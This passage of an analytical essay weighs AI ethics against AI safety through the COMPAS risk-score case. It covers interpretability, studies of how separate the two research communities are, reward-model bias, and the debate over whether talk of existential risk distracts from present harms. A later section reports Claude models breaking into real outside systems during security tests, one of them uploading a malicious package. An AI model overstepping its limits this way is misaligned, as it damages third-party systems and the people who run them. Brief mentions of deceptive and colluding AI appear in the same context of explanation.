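Deception does not fit this pattern. A system that understood what its overseers wanted, and hid the fact that it was doing something else, would not be failing because of a gap in its data. COMPAS can give a misleading score, but it has no beliefs about judges and no reason to mislead them. Christian granted that deception was "waiting for us at the end of that road". In 2021, however, he was more worried about systems that say whatever works, whether or not it is true, and he expected a long period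 of ordinary misalignment first. That is a reason to work on the ordinary failures first, but Christian also concedes, by granting that deception lies ahead, that the comparison with COMPAS eventually stops applying.

### Two kinds of transparency

Caruana's story also supports the claim about shared tools. He and his colleague noticed the asthma rule only because one of their models was a list of readable rules. Caruana realized that his neural network, trained on the same patients, must have learned the same pattern in a form nobody could read. Twenty years later, with better methods for building readable models, he found that the data also made chest pain, heart disease and being over 100 look good for patients. Shah called the case one of the best examples he had seen of the benefits of transparency.

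COMPAS was opaque because Northpointe kept the calculation secret to protect its business. A court order or a purchasing contract could have required the company to disclose it, without any new research. Large language models are opaque even to their developers, who can read every number in a model and still not know why it gives a particular answer. Christian said in 2021 that transparency research was about five years behind the most capable models.

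People also want explanations for different purposes. A safety researcher wants to predict and correct a model's behavior, while a defendant with a high score wants to know how to challenge it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that work on helping people contest decisions may not aim to improve the model. The tools do overlap when a court or hospital uses a model that its developers can't interpret, and this overlap should grow as public agencies adopt more complicated systems. For COMPAS, the main obstacle to explanation was commercial secrecy.

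### One field or two

Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer a way to defend Christian's conclusion without claiming that COMPAS resembles a superintelligence. They propose that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This definition covers work on bias and surveillance as well as on AI-assisted terrorism and systems that escape control. They reject any definition that sharply separates catastrophic harms from other harms.

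They argue that a good definition of AI safety should pass two tests. It should explain why the work that people already call AI safety belongs together, and it should help reduce harm. In their view, a definition based on future catastrophe fails the first test because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and much of it applies equally to small and large harms. They think it fails the second because it automatically gives some useful work lower priority and excludes experts who could help. They want researchers on both kinds of harm to share conferences and AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

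One worry is that a broader field would neglect catastrophes. They answer that work on catastrophe would still come first, but only if it reduced harm the most. This is persuasive as a principle, but they assume much of what the argument needs. They imagine a research community that ranks projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent, and such a community would of course be good at preventing harm. Real researchers disagree about how likely the catastrophes are, and redefining the field would not settle that disagreement.

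Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety, though broad, also leaves out some of the strongest objections to COMPAS. They say that questions of power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, and that work on accountability mainly seeks justice for people who have been harmed. Narayanan's question of whether a court may jail someone for a predicted crime, even if the scores show no racial gap, is one example.

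### Has the view "aged well"?

In the 2021 interview, Christian said that his view had "aged well" and that more people had come to agree with it than had moved away from it. He also reported seeing more joint papers by safety and fairness researchers. Two later studies of published papers show how separate the communities remained.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, had a language model check the matches, and kept 6,442 papers. They labeled each author as safety, ethics or mixed based on the keywords in that author's papers, and found that 83.1 percent of co-authorships stayed within one community.

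That figure probably makes the division look cleaner than it is. This part of the analysis covers only authors with at least two papers, and 51 percent of them counted as mixed. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the two communities, since the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between them. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the share was still 52.9 percent, so most of this concentration has little to do with safety and ethics. The study leaves out journals and preprints. It also measures co-authorship, and people can read and use each other's research without writing a paper together.

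Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what the papers say. They took 1,775 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 research groups and individuals. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field, and again on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The scores sorted the 3,536 papers with available full texts into four groups:

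| Way of relating to the other field | What the paper does | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Says little or nothing about the other field's positions and combines few ideas | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Connects both fields' concerns but avoids the disagreements | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Discusses the disagreements and builds on both fields | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Discusses the other field mainly to reject its approach | 32 |

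Disengagement accounts for 95.4 percent. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, and safety papers were somewhat more likely to attempt bridging, but all these groups are very small.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring also gives this label to papers that have no occasion to mention the other field. Most technical papers in any science would belong to this second group. The scores are also uncertain. When the two researchers checked 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only moderate at first, and became substantial after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores.

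Their survey of topics gives Christian's argument more support. Both fields study how to explain models, how to test them reliably and how to govern them, and they overlap most directly in studying how to teach AI human values. But some subjects belong almost entirely to one field. Safety papers deal with AI systems that collude or whose written reasoning misrepresents how they reached an answer. Ethics papers deal with racial disparity and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions, so COMPAS clearly belongs with the ethics topics.

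Neither study surveyed researchers on whether they agree with Christian, so he may be right that opinion has moved toward his view. But the studies show that if AI ethics and AI safety are a shared project, it has produced little shared work.

Christian has done some of that work himself. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), presented at the FAccT conference, studies reward models, a central tool of alignment. A reward model is a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then gives any answer a score. Developers use the scores to train chatbots. The researchers used ten publicly available reward models to score possible answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For each model, they tested every word and word fragment in its vocabulary, up to about 256,000.

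Christian and colleagues also compared the models with a website where volunteers choose which of two things ranks higher. The volunteers ranked "Black people" around 200th of 7,350 items, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. They suspect this is a side effect of training models to be harmless. If hateful answers about a group score badly, a model may learn to mark down any mention of the group. They have not shown that this is the cause, and the website's users are not a representative sample. One-word answers also give a model no context to judge by, and it is unclear how much of the bias reaches the finished chatbots.

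Still, this case fits Christian's argument much better than COMPAS does. A reward model is a measurable substitute for what people want, and developers train another system to score well on it. If the suspected cause is right, their attempt to make AI safe unintentionally produced the bias.

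## Does concern about existential risk distract from harms like COMPAS?

Christian hoped that readers who found COMPAS shocking would go on to worry about more advanced AI. But Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, had been using the same case since 2016 to argue that worry about advanced AI was leading people to neglect programs like COMPAS.

### Kate Crawford's articles of 2016

Crawford's New York Times essay, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, appeared in June 2016, a month after *Machine Bias*. She wrote that warnings from Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom about machines smarter than humans had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences". She called this hand-wringing a distraction from the discrimination that programmers were already building into software. Her most serious example was ProPublica's finding; another was cameras that misread Asian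 people as blinking. She thought the reason for the skewed predictions was unknown because Northpointe kept its formula secret. Within a few months, Chouldechova and others had explained, without seeing the formula, how such a skew could arise.

Crawford's closing lines, which the website Boing Boing reprinted, were about who gets to set priorities. She wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, and that perhaps the biggest threat to them was "an artificially intelligent apex predator". For people who already faced bias, she wrote, "the threats are here". Her point may explain how a field could overlook someone like Brisha Borden, but it is weaker as an argument against worrying about superintelligence, because a danger can be real even if the people who talk about it most have little else to fear.

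Crawford's next article was milder. In *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in Nature in October 2016, she and the law professor Ryan Calo wrote that hospitals and courts were already using AI although nobody had an agreed method for studying its lasting effects on people. The two had helped organize White House workshops on AI that summer. They cited ProPublica's finding and a 2013 study of Google searches, which found that searches for first names common among Black people were 25 percent more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-records checks.

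Crawford and Calo described three usual responses to such problems. Companies follow rules and fix what causes an outcry, designers consult future users about their values, and commentators invent thought experiments, such as the "robot apocalypse". Crawford and Calo considered all three valuable but insufficient, and proposed social-systems analysis, which would trace a system's effects on everyone involved, from its conception to its regulation. Police in Chicago, for example, used an algorithm to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. Researchers could compare the police data with residents' accounts, and ask whether the police use similar techniques to find officers likely to commit misconduct.

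Crawford and Calo wanted funders to spend much more on this work, but they did not say the money should come from superintelligence research. Other writers soon used the case in the same dispute. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) cited biased recidivism software and Crawford's "white guy problem" within a few sentences of each other.

### The 2023 pause letter

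The dispute became much louder after the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. This open letter called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signers, eventually almost 32,000, asked whether humanity should let machines spread propaganda, automate all jobs, and perhaps take control of civilization. Its notes cite Christian's *The Alignment Problem* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but also "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models.

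Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose paper was cited in the letter calling for an AI pause, criticized the letter within days. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". DAIR, Gebru's research institute, wrote in a summary published with its *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI follow from what people and corporations do with it, and that regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't ..."

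From the point of view of a defendant scored by COMPAS, the critics were largely right about the letter's priorities. Its signers wanted AI to become accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy and loyal, but did not mention fairness. The only research they named for public funding was technical safety research. A pause on training systems larger than GPT-4 would not have affected COMPAS. But they also asked for new regulators, a system of audits, and liability for harm caused by AI, all of which could help such a defendant.

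Two months later, leading researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That August, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Bender, 2023) called for scientific research into real harms in place of "glorified press releases about existential risks".

Critics rarely set out the whole distraction argument, but it goes roughly like this:

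1. Attention and money for dealing with AI's harms are limited.
2. Concern about existential risk takes them from present harms.
3. Present harms are certain, while existential risk is speculative.
4. People should therefore move attention and money from existential risk to present harms.

### Where the attention and money go

Attention and money are limited, but AI ethics and AI safety compete for them with the AI industry as well as with each other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of $25.2 billion for investment in generative AI in 2023. That November, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, less than 1 percent of that sum. A campaigner looking for money to audit risk scores might do better to seek it from the industry than from safety researchers. In *The A.I. Wars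 Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders largely side with AI ethics, but think society is "big enough to tackle more than one problem at a time".

Whether concern about existential risk takes resources from work on present harms is an empirical question. Swoboda and colleagues list four ways critics think it might: it could raise investment in AI, let technology executives dominate policy debates, help companies steer discussion toward the future, and lead politicians to write laws for future systems. They find little evidence for any of them. The popularity of ChatGPT, for instance, explains the investment boom better than fear of extinction. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias and job losses, and in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

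These examples show that politicians can attend to both, but not how much more they would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. The paper's second author also works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

Some evidence does point to a distraction. *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) noted that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current products. This is consistent with distraction, though it doesn't show that one decision caused the other. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes another worry, that a company can win credit for supporting regulation of future superintelligence while escaping rules on "lesser" technologies, which would include COMPAS.

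Crowded jails and the company's secrecy explain the harms from COMPAS much better than distraction by existential risk does. Courts in Florida and Wisconsin were already using the program by 2016, when few officials had thought about existential risk from AI.

### What Hoes and Gilardi tested

The best direct test concerns public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite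 real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. Every group in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third experiments. The headlines did not lower ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm, and those ratings also rose in the first experiment.

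One result did go in the direction critics predict. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and when they corrected for testing so many, this drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment had a larger sample and found no such drop. The earlier result was probably due to chance.

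The experiments therefore count against the idea that ordinary readers stop caring about bias once they hear about extinction, but they can't show what happens to funding or laws. A survey respondent can rate every danger 9 out of 10, while a foundation that funds one project has less money for the next. Hoes and Gilardi also measured reactions to a handful of headlines, not to years of lobbying, and did not study legislators or grantmakers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats funding and regulatory attention as open questions. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement than in the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and takes existential risk very seriously, went too far in *Worries about AI are usually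 complements not substitutes* when he cited the study as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

Advocates worried about extinction may even need to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that the public responds more to harms that affect their daily lives than to extinction. But their examples were jobs, relationships and mental health, so campaigns based on this finding might do little for people awaiting trial.

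### Certain harms and speculative ones

Even COMPAS, the standard example of harm from existing AI, is not a certain case. Nobody has established how much extra jail time it caused, and philosophers still argue over whether its error rates were unfair. But COMPAS was used to score real people, while human extinction caused by AI remains hypothetical.

The usual answer is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. The philosopher Huw Price makes this argument in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 Nature editorial against talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 400 million lives. Even if the estimate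 is a thousand times too high, the expected loss is 400,000.

Swoboda and colleagues add that humanity would probably get only one chance to handle a dangerous superintelligence. Extinction would be permanent, whereas Judge Babler could reconsider Paul Zilly's sentence after learning more about COMPAS, even if he couldn't give back time already served.

This is a good reason to spend something on existential risk, but it doesn't settle how much. The benefit of a project is the loss multiplied by how much the project reduces the probability of that loss, and for most safety research nobody knows the size of that reduction. It may be close to zero, and it could even be negative if the research helps companies build dangerous systems sooner. The benefit of changing a county's bail rules is smaller but much easier to check, because someone can count the people released.

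Multiplying also leaves out who bears the harm. Bristow and colleagues associate AI safety with utilitarian values, which count everyone's interests equally, and AI ethics with the view that people who are already the most burdened have a special claim. Someone could accept the 5 percent estimate and still think that a state must first stop jailing people unfairly. But extinction would kill disadvantaged people along with everyone else, so this view hardly justifies ignoring the risk of extinction.

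Events in 2026 made some of these dangers less speculative. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

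Here, an AI system caused damage outside its test environment while pursuing a task, and a human mistake made this possible. Safety researchers had warned about such accidents, which in 2016 they had to illustrate with an imaginary cleaning robot. The system was not plotting against humanity, and the later steps toward catastrophe, in which people try to stop a system and fail, remain hypothetical.

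Forecasters also now expect highly capable AI sooner. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a later median estimate of 2040 for full automation. These forecasts concern capability, and a very capable system need not be dangerous. Still, even Erdil's date is only 14 years away, which is less time than the 18 years since Broward County adopted COMPAS.

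Even if existential risk were as speculative as it seemed in 2016, it would not follow that money should move from reducing it to addressing harms like COMPAS. Moving the money helps only if it does more good there, and that depends on the particular projects.

### The complaint from the other side

Safety researchers, in turn, complain that proposals from AI ethics are hard to turn into engineering. Crawford and Calo's social-systems analysis is supposed to consider all possible effects on all parties, which no programmer could finish doing. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by contrast, gave engineers five problems they could start on. Bristow and colleagues note that social problems are much harder to tackle than technical ones, yet AI ethicists expect developers to address them. Some people in AI safety go further and think it is pointless to fix biased algorithms while ignoring the larger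 threat of uncontrollable AI.

One reply is that AI ethics has already produced a great deal of engineering, which Narayanan thinks drew attention away from the courts. Crawford and Calo objected similarly to designers' existing tools for taking account of people's values. Those tools are generally based on the assumption that someone will build the system, and they give little help in deciding whether anyone should.

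Many proposals from AI ethics are also addressed to public officials rather than developers. A legislature can abolish money bail, and a county can refuse to buy software with a secret formula, without any engineer solving a technical problem. The pause letter's main demand didn't require a technical solution either. The complaint is fair when ethicists ask developers to satisfy a vague principle, but fixing the problems with COMPAS required decisions from judges and officials at least as much as better code.

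### What "near-term" and "long-term" mean

People on both sides often call harms like COMPAS "near-term" and existential risk "long-term". In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argue that these labels mix up four distinctions: how capable the AI is, when its effects occur, and how certain and how extreme those effects are. The table applies all four to COMPAS and to the scenario safety researchers fear most.

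| Distinction | COMPAS | Takeover by a superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | A simple score, in use for many years | Beyond existing systems |
| **Timing of impact** | Immediate, though a jail term can affect someone for decades | Within a few years, much later or never, depending on the forecaster |
| **Certainty** | Good evidence on error rates, little on extra time in jail | Very uncertain |
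| **Extremity** | Severe for some defendants, but limited in scale | Extinction or permanent loss of control |

The two cases differ greatly in capability and extremity, but less in the other features. Other cases combine these features differently. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes how existing kinds of AI could make other existential risks worse without any superintelligence. Such harms would be extreme and uncertain, but come from fairly ordinary systems. Anthropic's test incidents involved very capable models and caused immediate, well-documented and fairly limited harm. A funder who prefers the "near-term" therefore still has to decide what to do about both.

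The terms also imply judgments. Bristow and colleagues point out that "near-term" can make people who work on discrimination sound short-sighted, even though discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, and that "long-term" flatters people who apply it to themselves. Using "safety" only for extinction risk implies that biased software in policing or the courts does not endanger the people it is used on.

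### Bender's objection to a "schism"

Bristow and colleagues also describe how each side caricatures the other. AI ethics researchers supposedly care only about present social harms, blame them on human prejudice, and dismiss recent progress in AI as hype. AI safety researchers supposedly care only about extinction, treat it as a technical problem, and take their philosophy from effective altruism. Many researchers fit neither description, and both groups want stronger regulation and don't trust technology companies to govern themselves. Bristow and colleagues think one of the main real disagreements is over how likely AI is to escape human control.

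Bender rejects the idea that there are two sides to reconcile. In a July 2023 essay, *Talking about a "schism" is ahistorical*, she objected to journalists' descriptions of a split between AI ethics and AI safety. A schism divides people who once belonged together, and in her view these groups never did. Their separate origins support her on this point.

But Bender's criticism goes well beyond the history. Bristow and colleagues cite her essay as claiming that AI safety's concerns are rooted in eugenics and that its work contains nothing of value. Even if some of the field's founders held objectionable views, that would not be evidence about whether a model will break into a hospital's computers. Bristow and colleagues recommend separating the idea of AI safety from objectionable versions of it, and think most people in the field would welcome more cooperation. Some in AI ethics would first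 want a concession that talk of extinction benefits technology companies whether or not the danger is real.
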